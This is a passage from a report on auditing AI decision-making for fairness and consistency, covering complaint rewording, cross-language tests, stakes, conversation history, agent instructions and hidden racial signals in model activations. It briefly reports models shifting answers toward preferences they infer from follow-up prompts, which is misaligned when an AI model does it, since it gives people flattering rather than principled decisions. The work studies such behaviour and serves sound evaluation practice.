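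On average, versions in the style of older, college-educated or better-off writers received only slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap in how often groups got money was 0.47 percentage points, when GPT-4o mini judged college and high school styles. That is a relative difference of about 5 percent, since GPT-4o mini awarded money to only 8.6 percent of versions. In a larger sample that included the complaints from Priest's exploratory work, GPT-4o mini's gap between high and low socioeconomic status was 0.84 points.

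The results for individual complaints look quite different:

| System | Versions that got money | Chance that two versions get different money decisions | Complaints whose 36 versions disagreed about money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| JEV | 8.6% or 11.4%, to match | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

Someone whose complaint gets money from GPT-4o mini would lose it in another randomly chosen style about 22 percent of the time. For GPT-5 mini, the figure is about 28 percent. The 22 percent figure is much higher than the 3.8 percent chance that two versions of a complaint get different results, because most complaints never get money in any style. In half of those disagreements, or 1.9 percent of all pairs, the first version gets the money, and 1.9 percent divided by the 8.6 percent of versions that get money is about 22 percent.

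Rewording a case can change individual decisions while the gap between groups stays small, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that, among 1,000 people, 30 would get money only if they wrote like a college graduate, and another 30 only if they didn't. The gap between the two styles is zero, but the outcome for 60 people depends on how they write. An audit therefore needs to report how often rewording a complaint changes the decision, separately from the difference between groups.

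Some of these flips would happen without any rewording. When GPT-4o mini judged identical texts again days later, it changed its decision 2.8 percent of the time. That figure includes changes between no action and a correction, so the rate for money alone is probably lower, but it could still explain much of the 3.8 percent. Measuring this rate directly for each system would show how much of the instability comes from the wording.

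For JEV, Priest divided up the variation in the probability of money between versions of the same complaint:

| Source of variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Which model did the rewriting | 47% |
| Wording of the particular rewrite | 39% |
| Order of the options and random noise | 12% |
| Style effects that appeared with both rewriters | 1.6% |

Each rewriting model wrote only one version per style, so the 39 percent could include some effects of style that appeared with only one of those models. Even so, JEV's answer for a given complaint depended far more on incidental wording than on anything the 36 styles had in common. The breakdown doesn't cover GPT-4o mini or GPT-5 mini because it requires probabilities, and those models gave only single answers.

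The systems did respond to facts. Priest had GPT-4o mini edit 200 complaints, either adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss or making the problem the customer's own mistake. The difference in decisions between these edits was 49 times the largest average gap between styles for GPT-4o mini, 75 times for JEV and 387 times for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's ratio is so high because its style gaps were close to zero. The added bank error actually moved its decisions less than it moved GPT-4o mini's. The edits were also drastic, and the ratios compare them with average gaps, so they don't measure how often a new wording changes one person's result.

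GPT-4o mini's gaps came mostly from the most recognizable style cues. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (money), its education gap was 0.053 when JEV could identify the intended education level from the text and 0.009 when it could not. Vocabulary, grammar and politeness accounted for more of the gap than the evidence or harm described. The gaps between groups of real complainants may be larger or smaller, because models wrote these complaints in stereotyped styles.

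### Checking that a rewrite keeps the facts

A flip is evidence of sensitivity to style only if the rewriting preserves the facts. A tester can compare versions of short templates, like those in the dialysis table, by eye. But a model that rewrites a whole letter may drop a date or weaken a claim, for example by turning "the bank made an error" into "I think the bank may have made an error".

Priest's procedure can be adapted to other cases. Software first checks that each rewrite keeps the original's dollar amounts and years. For the dialysis patients, it would check ages, chances of success and waiting times. Readers who don't know the decisions then compare each rewrite with the original and list every change in amounts, dates, the order of events, responsibility, certainty or what the claimant asks for. They also judge whether each change could reasonably affect the outcome. Some rewrites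 should contain deliberate factual changes, to test whether the readers notice them.

Priest's audit used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 as readers, and they caught 99 and 98 percent of the deliberate changes, respectively. Claude found a material change in 3.3 percent of the ordinary rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7 percent, but both flagged the same rewrite in only 1.8 percent. They agreed on obvious changes but not on subtle ones, so a person should review a sample of the cases where they differ.

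Excluding the doubtful rewrites barely changed the result. In the audited complaints, GPT-4o mini made different money decisions for two versions of the same complaint 5.0 percent of the time. The rate was 4.7 percent after Priest removed the versions that either reader had flagged or whose dollar amounts didn't match, so changed facts were not the main cause of the instability. A study with too few cases to repeat this comparison could instead have people approve every rewrite before it is given to the models.

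### Rewriting everything in one style

If style causes the gaps, rewriting every complaint in the same style before the decision might remove them. Priest tested this on 500 complaints by having GPT-4o mini rewrite all 36 versions in plain, polite English and in chronological order. On the 0-to-2 scale, GPT-4o mini's education gap shrank by 94 percent and its socioeconomic gap by 87 percent, while its response to the factual edits barely changed.

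The improvement was smaller for money. The education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 points and the socioeconomic gap from 0.80 to 0.42, though the true remaining gaps could be zero or somewhat larger than measured. Priest also repeated the test with new decisions on 100 complaints, too few to confirm the reduction.

JEV slightly favored the older and college-educated styles before the same rewriting, and favored the younger and high school styles by nearly as much afterward. Some vocabulary differences remained after the rewriting and may have contributed to this reversal. A remedy that works for one system can therefore introduce a new bias in another, so it needs to be tested on each system.

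Standardizing the style also did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. Each plain version is itself a rewrite with its own incidental wording. Priest then had GPT-4o mini judge each complaint in three standard styles and took the majority decision. This required three times as many decisions, and the probability that two versions would get different money decisions fell only from 4.1 to 3.6 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

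Standardized complaints were also less emotional. Distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, and some regulators expect firms to notice this. Priest therefore recommends using the standardized text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human review.

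## Asking in another language

Translating a case changes every word but should keep every fact, so it is the most thorough kind of rewording. Suppose a clinic gives a model the dialysis case in both English and Spanish. If the model picks Patient B in English and Patient A in Spanish, then who gets treated depends on the language of the form.

### Whether an answer may follow its speakers' norms

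People disagree about whether that is an error. For *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between two positions. One is that the right answer depends on facts and evidence, so it should be the same in every language. The other is that communities understand illness and good care differently, so an answer may follow the norms of the people who speak the language. About 81 percent of anthropologists favored adapting the answer, while 54 percent of medical professionals and 61 percent of language-technology researchers favored consistency.

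The language of a question doesn't establish which medical guidelines apply. Guidelines belong to health systems, and they differ between countries even when doctors have the same evidence. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. The best argument for adapting answers to the language is that a model trained mostly on English text may otherwise apply one culture's norms to everybody.

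A public service that makes decisions in several languages needs to apply the same priorities in all of them, because its claimants compete for the same beds and budget. If an English speaker and a Spanish speaker both need the last dialysis place, a model can't follow both groups' norms when those norms conflict. If priorities differed by language, bilingual applicants could also improve their chances by switching languages. The service can still adopt local norms, but it should write them into the instructions for every language.

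A triage experiment shows what can happen when a model has to guess the setting. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old with headaches, nausea and blurred vision to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The model rated the case about equally severe in all of them, but how often it recommended the emergency room varied:

| Language | No location given | Patient in the United States |
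| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Wong concludes that the model infers the patient's country from the language and applies that country's customs. The rate fell from 30 to 7 percent when the English-speaking patient was placed in Tokyo, which supports this conclusion. But stating the location, which Wong recommends as a remedy, widened the gap between the highest and lowest rates across languages from 30 to 57 points. If location were the whole explanation, the gap should have narrowed. Perhaps the model assumed that a Chinese speaker in the United States was a visitor without a regular doctor. The experiment covers only one case and one model, and no other patient was competing for care.

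### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) presents MultiTP, the largest test with competing claimants. MultiTP adapts the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human judgments on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The groups at risk differ in species, gender, fitness, social status, age or number. For example, the car might have to hit either a boy or an elderly man.

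The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into the other languages with Google Translate, and presented each one in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. They tested 19 models at temperature 0. To discourage refusals, they ended each prompt with the beginning of an answer, so the model only had to complete a sentence about whom the car should save.

For each language, the study calculated how often a model spared the favored group on six attributes, such as the young, the larger group or people of higher status. The standard deviation of these percentages between languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7, depending on the model. The formula combines all six attributes, so dividing the result by √6 gives a typical shift of about 6 to 10 percentage points per attribute.

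For Llama 3.1 70B, whose choices were closest to people's, the typical shift is about 7 points. If age, number and status each moved by that much, its priorities in about two thirds of the languages would fall within these ranges:

| Llama 3.1 70B spared | Average | Approximate range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The young over the old | 76% | 69–84% |
| More people over fewer | 80% | 73–88% |
| Higher status over lower | 66% | 58–73% |

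In most languages, the model would still favor the same side, though the strength of that preference would vary. The true ranges for these three attributes may be narrower, because some of the variation came from other attributes. In 24 languages, including Georgian and Filipino, the model gave animals more weight than in the rest. In another group, including Hungarian and Kazakh, it had almost no preference for fit people.

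For age, the choice of model mattered more than a typical change of language. Averaged over languages, the seven Llama models spared the young from 48 to 77 percent of the time. Wording mattered too. When Jin and colleagues rephrased the opening sentence in 14 languages, two Llama 3 models' answers differed between the two versions in about 19 percent of pairs. A flip rate between languages should therefore be compared with the flip rates for rewordings in one language and for exact repeats.

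The researchers found no sign that models matched human preferences less well in languages with fewer speakers. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions of speakers but little text online. A model that half understands a language and often guesses may also end up closer to the human average, because people's average preferences are moderate, while some models always choose the same side.

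All 19 models in MultiTP date from 2024 or earlier, and several are much older. MultiTP is good evidence that language could change models' priorities, but it doesn't show how much language changes them in current models.

### Newer models and other decisions

Some newer models answer political questions very consistently across languages, but others don't, so a buyer can't assume consistency. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the votes and Claude on 93.8 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for Llama and 50 percent for Mistral.

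Judgments of urgency look less stable. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), 51.5 percent of the cases that a model had rated "Medium" in English became "High" in translation. If translated and English cases shared a queue, this shift would move translated cases ahead of equally urgent English ones.

Prices can shift even further. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money a user should accept in return for an inconvenience. Asking in a language other than English nearly always raised the amount, sometimes by a factor of up to 100, and the increases did not clearly follow the cost of living. An aid agency that lets a model set the size of grants should test the amounts separately from the rankings, since a model could rank applicants the same way in two languages and still pay one group far more.

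### Whether the differences follow local norms

The evidence mostly suggests that models' answers differ between languages for reasons other than having learned each community's values. If learned values did explain the differences, the case for adaptation would be stronger.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in six languages. The models judged whether actions were permissible, not who should receive something. One benchmark uses judgments collected separately from speakers of each language, so a model that had adopted local norms should do well in all six. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, models scored 0.75 in English, between 0.57 and 0.63 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The Hindi judgments may have been harder to predict, but a score this low gives little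 reason to think the models were following Hindi speakers' norms.

The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. The researchers classified only one model's explanations by ethical theory. That model reasoned most often about consequences in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were most common.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) comes closer to real allocation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite decided whom a robot should help first in nine scenarios, such as a choice between three hotel guests and one wheelchair user during an evacuation. The models answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four styles of prompt and 100 answers to each version, they made 57,600 decisions.

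The researchers checked whether models favored the larger group, the younger person or the higher-status person most strongly in the countries where Moral Machine participants had done so. The rank correlation between the models' order of countries and the human order was only 0.086. Naming the country in the prompt did not help. Describing the country's tendencies with examples raised the correlation to 0.319, which suggests that anyone who wants a model to follow local norms has to spell them out.

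Ng and Kasneci treat the same answer in every country as a failure to adapt. In nearly half of the results comparing larger and smaller groups, the models did not distinguish between the countries, usually because they always helped the larger group. People running a service that should follow one rule in every language would count that as a success. Because the same data can pass or fail depending on the standard, the tester has to choose the standard first.

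In the status scenarios, DeepSeek R1 favored the lower-status person in at least 10 of 12 English results, but the higher-status person in at least 8 of 12 Chinese ones. This reversal is inconsistent across languages, and it doesn't reflect differences between countries either, since human participants in all four countries leaned toward the higher-status person and differed only in how strongly. However, the higher-status person was always option A. If DeepSeek's position bias differs between English and Chinese, it could explain part of the reversal.

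### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

When a model gets a case in Chinese, it may also reason in Chinese, and either change could affect the decision. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by testing all four combinations of input and reasoning language in English and Chinese. Models read 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark, and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test.

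For Baidu's model Ernie, the share of Reddit writers it condemned was:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Case in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

An ordinary test would compare only the top left and bottom right cells and find a drop of 24 points. The full table shows that the reasoning language causes nearly all of that drop. Switching the reasoning language lowers the rate by 21 or 27 points, while switching the language of the case changes the rate by less than 3.

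Ernie is an extreme example. Across nine models, Li and colleagues report that changing the reasoning language shifted the condemnation rate on the Reddit cases by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the case language shifted it by 3.5. Averages calculated from the rates they list for each model are larger, about 11 and 7 points. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of figures, but the often-quoted factor of two is uncertain.

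The language a case is written in affects individual verdicts more than these averages suggest. On the Reddit conflicts, changing it flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. On the Chinese dilemmas, it flipped clearly more in four of the nine models. The case-language flips went in both directions, so they mostly canceled out in the average, much as they did when Priest rewrote complaints in different styles.

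The researchers also estimated how much weight each model gave to considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness. The order of these weights stayed similar across the four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, so the models seem to have changed mainly in how harshly they judged. How this shift affects allocation depends on how the system compares patients. If both patients are described in the same language, extra leniency may help them equally and leave the choice unchanged. If the system scores each patient's file in that patient's own language and then ranks everyone in one list, the shift favors patients whose language leads to more lenient scores.

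These results may not carry over to allocating scarce resources, because the dilemmas are about how people treat each other and involve no competition for resources. The results also cover only English and Chinese. The instruction to reason in Chinese described the model as a native Chinese speaker, so the model may have adopted a persona as well as a language. Asking for Chinese reasoning with English moral standards reduced the effect by 12 to 33 percent, so persona could be part of the cause.

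### Separating language from translation

Mazeika and colleagues found that whole rankings correlate strongly across seven languages, but a test of allocation needs to compare individual choices and exchange rates. It also has to rule out poor translation. For the dialysis case, a tester could run these versions:

| Case | Reasoning | What it helps to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English original | English | The baseline, including repeats |
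| Reworded English | English | Sensitivity to wording |
| First Spanish translation | English | Language of the case |
| Second, independent Spanish translation | English | Translation error |
| First translation, put back into English | English | Facts lost in translation |
| First Spanish translation | Spanish | Language of the reasoning |

Suppose the model picks Patient B 70 percent of the time in English and 55 percent with the first Spanish translation. If a second translation gives 57 percent, the drop probably comes from Spanish itself. If it gives 69 percent, the first translation is the more likely cause. When Li and colleagues replaced their original translations of the Reddit cases with Google's, the gap between the all-English and all-Chinese versions shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points. The change could be due to chance, but it shows why one translation isn't enough. The reasoning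 language still had the larger effect with Google's translations.

Back-translation, the fifth row, catches missing or altered facts. Wong used it as a control. The model sent the Japanese case to the emergency room 0 percent of the time, but 37 percent once it had translated the case into English, close to the 30 percent for the original English. The Japanese text therefore contained the necessary facts. A different system should do the back-translation, since a model may correct its own mistakes when translating back, which would hide them.

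Fluent speakers should then compare every version with the original, a check that automatic similarity scores can't replace. "Frenemy" and a Chinese expression with much the same meaning scored only 0.43 out of 1 on one such measure. Speakers should also look for changes that read naturally but alter the case. Some of the Chinese versions in that study replaced YouTube with a Chinese platform. This is harmless in a family quarrel, but replacing a patient's name, hospital or currency could change who the patient seems to be.

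The speakers' ratings also need checking. For MultiTP, Jin and colleagues collected ratings for 44 languages, 11 of which had a single rater. English scored only 4.53 out of 5, although it needed no translation. Having several people rate each language, and adding a few deliberate errors to the translations, would show how far to trust the scores.

The languages should include some with little training text, which models may understand less well. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, had bilingual speakers verify their translations and used a second translation system to look for errors. Even with these checks, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on short moral questions was 88 percent in English and 63 percent in Indonesian. That model is old, but the risk remains for small models and rare languages. An easy case, in which one patient has far better odds, can show whether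 a model understands the text well enough for its harder choices to be informative.

A model may not reason in the language it is asked to use. In the study by Li and colleagues, some models almost never switched to English when the case was in Chinese, and two others could not reason in Chinese at all. The tester should check the language of the reasoning where it is visible, and also run the system exactly as users will encounter it.

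Refusals should be counted separately for each language. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) found that 1 percent of sessions failed in English but 38 percent failed in Arabic, partly because Gemini blocked many of the Arabic prompts. In the Swiss study, Mistral voted yes 17 percent of the time in German and 82 percent in Romansh, but the Romansh figure leaves out the 42 percent of questions it refused. Counting those refusals as no would lower that figure to about 48 percent.

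These studies present each case entirely in one language. A public service also needs to test mixed cases, with Patient A's file in English and Patient B's in Spanish, and then with the languages swapped. If the English file has an advantage in both versions, the tester can express it in percentage points of success, as with the advantage of being listed first.

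## Raising the stakes and changing the setting

A faithful translation leaves both the patients and the decision as they were. In use, a model also meets cases in which more depends on its answer, and it often answers in the middle of other work. These two kinds of change need separate tests. The stakes are what the claimants can gain or lose, so raising them changes the case itself. The setting is everything around the case, including the earlier conversation, the model's larger task, its tools and whether its answer takes effect. For the dialysis patients, the changes might look like this:

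| Change | Kind | Should it move the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinic will treat both patients and is only deciding who goes first | Stakes | It may |
| Patient B's lead in the chance of success grows from 20 to 30 points | Stakes | Only toward Patient B |
| The choice is between ten patients like A and ten like B | Stakes | Usually not |
| The model can see its answer to an earlier question | Setting | No |
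| The model is drafting a news article about the clinic | Setting | No |
| A tool looks up the patients' records | Setting | Only if it returns new facts |
| The answer books the place instead of advising a nurse | Setting | No, though more referrals may be reasonable |

Letting a parent of small children go first does little harm to the other patient if the clinic will treat both within a month, but the other patient could die if it can treat only one. A model can therefore give family duties more weight in scheduling than in rationing and still follow a coherent policy.

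A choice between ten patients like A and ten like B keeps the group sizes equal. On the logarithmic curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, going from one patient to ten adds the same amount, *a* ln 10, to both utilities, so the gap between them doesn't change. A model whose preference reverses with the larger groups must value extra patients differently in the two groups, and no single exchange rate describes its choices.

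### One sentence, with and without the earlier answer

Gibson and colleagues tested the effect of conversation history using a scenario about two hospital patients with the same condition. Person A had an 85 percent chance of successful treatment, while Person B had an 82.5 percent chance in one version and 78.75 percent in another. Success would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Person A's expected benefit was therefore 17 QALYs, compared with 16.5 or 15.75 for Person B.

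The researchers instructed the models to focus on clinical considerations and report a probability for each patient. They then asked again, adding one sentence of social background, for example that Person A had no dependents and Person B was a primary caregiver. Other versions described Person B as a parent, a veteran, a woman, an older adult, a person with first-generation status, or someone from a lower-income or minority background.

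In one setup, the sentence arrived as a follow-up in the same conversation, so the model could see its first answer. In the other, a new conversation presented the case and the sentence together. The researchers compared the setups in the low-stakes version with the smaller gap, running each combination of model and attribute 20 times. The sentence's effect differed reliably in 16 of the 32 combinations, when chance alone would produce one or two:

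| Model | Reliable differences, out of 8 | Moved further toward Person B with its answer visible | Moved further toward Person B with its answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Learning that Person B was a caregiver raised GPT-5 mini's rate of recommending Person B by 81 percentage points when the model could see its earlier answer, but by only 2.5 points when it couldn't. DeepSeek mostly showed the opposite pattern and seemed to keep its first answer when it could see it.

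Gibson and colleagues suspect that the models read too much into the follow-up. Someone who asks the same question again with a new fact presumably means the fact to matter. Three controls narrow this explanation. The models' answers didn't shift reliably when the researchers repeated the case word for word, said that there was no new clinical information, or added that one patient's case number was odd and the other's even. Repeating the question or adding an arbitrary fact is therefore not enough to reliably change a model's answer. The fact probably has to be one that people might consider relevant.

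The experiment changed two things at once, because a model that saw its earlier answer also received the sentence as a separate message. To tell their effects apart, a tester could keep the follow-up but replace the model's first answer with a neutral acknowledgment. If the shift remained, the timing of the sentence would be the cause.

In the main experiment, the social description always went to Person B, the patient with the worse odds. Gibson and colleagues also swapped it, so that Person A became the caregiver or the veteran. GPT-5 mini then moved toward Person A in all 32 combinations of attribute, severity and gap. The shift reversed in 23 combinations for Kimi, 18 for DeepSeek and 13 for GPT-5.2. The swap is good evidence that GPT-5 mini responds to the description and not just to Person B's position. It is weak evidence for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, since shifts in random directions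 would reverse about half the time. Some of GPT-5 mini's movement may also be a general drift toward the patient with better odds, because it moved toward Person A even for the descriptions of sex, which had no meaningful effect in the main experiment.

Other evidence on conversation history is mixed. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, two models changed which factor they put first when they could see their earlier answers. Hosseini and colleagues found that models still mostly chose a lottery when they saw each question without the history. Gibson and colleagues ran short checks on newer models, using the two most influential attributes under the conditions most likely to produce a shift. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't shift, and GPT-5.4 mini shifted slightly for caregivers. The large effects in GPT-5 mini therefore don't appear in every model, although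 these checks left out the other six attributes.

### Higher stakes, wider gaps and loaded words

In the same study's low-stakes version, both patients would get treatment and the model decided who went first. In the high-stakes version, only one treatment slot remained. With their earlier answers visible, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini gave the social information less weight when the stakes were high. Kimi gave it slightly less weight, and DeepSeek gave it slightly more.

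A hospital might well want the pattern in the two GPT models, because caregiving is easier to defend as a tiebreaker when nobody goes untreated. But the effects were small and their direction varied between models, so a tester can't assume that higher stakes make a model stick to clinical facts.

The medical cases in the study by Hosseini and colleagues also differ in stakes, since hip replacements are rarely lifesaving. Models gave the treatment to the patient who had never smoked in 23 percent of hip trials, 16 percent of kidney trials and 12 percent of lung cancer trials. These differences weren't statistically reliable across models. Even if they had been, they would be hard to attribute to stakes, because smoking also played a different role in the hip version.

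The gap in expected benefit had a clearer effect than severity. The models' answers shifted more, and their recommendations changed more often, when Person B was 0.5 QALYs behind than when Person B was 1.25 behind. In exploratory runs with gaps of 2.5 and 5 QALYs, the recommendations rarely changed.

A fixed trade-off predicts that the flip rate will fall as the gap widens, so this pattern is not a sign of an unstable priority. Since success is worth 20 QALYs, gaps of 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5 QALYs correspond to 2.5, 6.25 and 12.5 percentage points of success. If being a caregiver is worth five points to a model, the model should reverse its recommendation at the smallest gap but not at the others. GPT-5 mini often switched to the caregiver at 2.5 points and sometimes still did at 6.25, so being a caregiver is probably worth between 2.5 and 12.5 points to it in this format.

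The flip rate needs a second measure beside it because a model's probabilities can shift a lot without changing its recommendation. DeepSeek's probabilities moved further toward caregivers than any other model's, but it switched its recommendation in only 19 percent of runs, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek had often started with Person B well below 50 percent, so even a large shift left Person A ahead.

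Gibson and colleagues also described three attributes in more moral language. "Lower-income" became "disadvantaged", a minority background became a "marginalized" one, and the caregiver was described as having "significant family responsibilities". GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose from 68 to 94 percent for income and from 61 to 92 percent for race. The moral wording for race shifted all four models further toward Person B, but the wording for caregivers made no notable difference.

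The researchers interpret this as further evidence that models follow a preference they detect in the prompt. Another explanation is that the wording changes the case, since "disadvantaged" implies that someone has been treated unfairly or has less to fall back on, and a model might treat that as a reason to help. As with loaded labels, a tester could check this by stating the same facts in both versions, for example that neither patient's background affects their access to care or their recovery.

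### Four writing tasks and a plain question

Trhlik and colleagues changed the deployment context, the larger task within which a model makes its choice. They had five models choose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A neutral version contained only the question. In the other versions, the researchers named the task in a line before the question and added a line after it telling the model to reason within that task before choosing.

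The researchers used 50 outcomes involving human lives, animals, money, world events, AI systems' power and the model's own survival. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of outcomes 20 times in every context, giving 122,500 answers per model. The researchers then fitted a separate Thurstonian model to the answers from each context.

The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Yet 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank reliably between at least two of the five contexts, and 21.9 percent did so between any given pair. The correlation is high partly because the outcomes vary so widely, from nuclear war to a gift of one dollar. Among the outcomes about human lives, the two least similar contexts correlated at 0.71 for the average model and 0.42 for Qwen.

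In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given region for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Exchange rates also varied across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and this multiple ranged from 1.69 for Llama 8B to 3.68 for Claude. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" fixed at zero, so each rate measures how many times as far one outcome is from no change as another. It would equal a number of lives only if utility grew in proportion to the number of people saved, and the earlier logarithmic curves suggest that it doesn't.

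To check that context matters more than wording or chance, the researchers ran two controls. Both used only Llama 70B and a different task, ranking 15 countries on traits such as the coolness of their people, democracy and life expectancy:

| What changed | Comparisons with a reliable difference |
| --- | --- |
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

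About 5 percent of comparisons would look reliable by chance, so temperature had no visible effect and paraphrasing had little. Context clearly mattered more for this model and these rankings. The controls don't show whether the same is true for exchange rates between lives or for the other four models. Reassuringly, the broad patterns in both experiments also appeared when the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

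All four added contexts are writing tasks, and none resembles the work of allocating resources. A Reddit post has an audience and a familiar tone, so a model may pick the option that makes the better post. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's priorities change or only its guess about what the user expects. For the dialysis case, more relevant contexts would be summarizing referral letters, updating a waiting list and answering a doctor's message. The study is a good reason to test those contexts, but it can't predict how large their effects will be.

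### Lending and triage under agent instructions

A model that works as an agent may plan, debate or look up information before it decides. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling models to do this changes how they treat people whose names suggest different races and genders. In lending, the model approved or rejected a loan and set one of five interest-rate tiers. In triage, it decided whether to escalate a case and rated its urgency from 1 to 5. Each domain had 12 profiles, and each profile appeared under names suggesting six groups: White, Black and Hispanic men and women.

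The table shows how far apart Claude Haiku's scores for the six groups were, divided by the spread that its own random variation would produce:

| Instruction | Lending | Triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide directly | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Decide directly, with a longer prompt | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Reason step by step first | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Imagine a debate between an advocate and a skeptic | 0.72 | 0.82 |
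| Ask for more information if needed | 0.82 | 0.68 |

A value above 1 would suggest that names matter more than noise, and none of these is close to 1. The only other model in these two domains, Llama 3.1 8B, had one high value in lending, 2.40, when it could ask for more information. But the order of the groups wasn't consistent across profiles, as it should be if the model favored one group. No difference between groups in lending or triage was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

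Twelve profiles are too few to rule out a small bias. In hiring, Morla and colleagues found four effects that became significant only when they doubled the number of profiles from 12 to 24. White men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Testing more profiles could also reveal small biases in lending and triage.

The benchmark also tests how models respond to instructions more than how they act as agents. Every decision took a single request to the model, the debate was imaginary, and a model that asked for more information never received any. The experiments therefore couldn't detect problems that could arise with real lookups, such as a lookup returning different facts for different claimants or a model searching one claimant's file more thoroughly than another's.

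The study's most useful result for testing settings is a correction to its first draft. That draft reported substantial bias because the spread across six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeated answers. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers. With bell-shaped noise, the ratio is 2.25 on average even when the groups don't differ.

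The same mistake is easy to make with settings. If a model picks Patient B 90 percent of the time in every setting, two of its answers will disagree 18 percent of the time, which is its noise floor. If a tester collects one answer from each of five settings, at least two of the five will disagree 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵). A tester who compared the 41 percent with the 18 percent would wrongly conclude that the settings had affected the model's choices.

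The factor of 2.47 from the writing tasks also compares the extremes of five contexts. Two of those contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55, which is a better guide to the effect of changing the setting. That factor includes some noise, so it should be compared with the factor from repeating the experiment in one context. In the dialysis case, a shift by a factor of 1.55 would raise the weight of each year of age from 0.6 to 0.93 points of success. The 25 years between the patients would then offset about 23 points, which would still be enough to move the place from Patient B, who has a 20-point lead, to Patient A if both had waited equally long.

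### Equal approval rates and a hidden signal

A model that treats two groups alike in one setting may not do so in another. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name, so an ordinary audit would find no bias.

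The researchers then compared the model's internal activations for the two sets of names. The average difference grew through almost all of the model's 48 layers and nearly vanished in the last one. To see whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the activations while the model processed an application. In the middle layers, shifting the activations for 32 approved applications with White names toward the Black-name pattern turned nearly all the approvals into denials. The opposite shift rarely turned denials into approvals for applications with Black names. Adding the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect, so a change of names alone doesn't explain the result.

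This shows that the model retains information about race in a form that can change its decisions, but not that ordinary use is likely to trigger such changes. The average difference was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations, and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40. Results also varied by model. The intervention worked best on applications with Black names in Qwen 2.5 14B and didn't reliably change decisions in Llama 3.1 8B.

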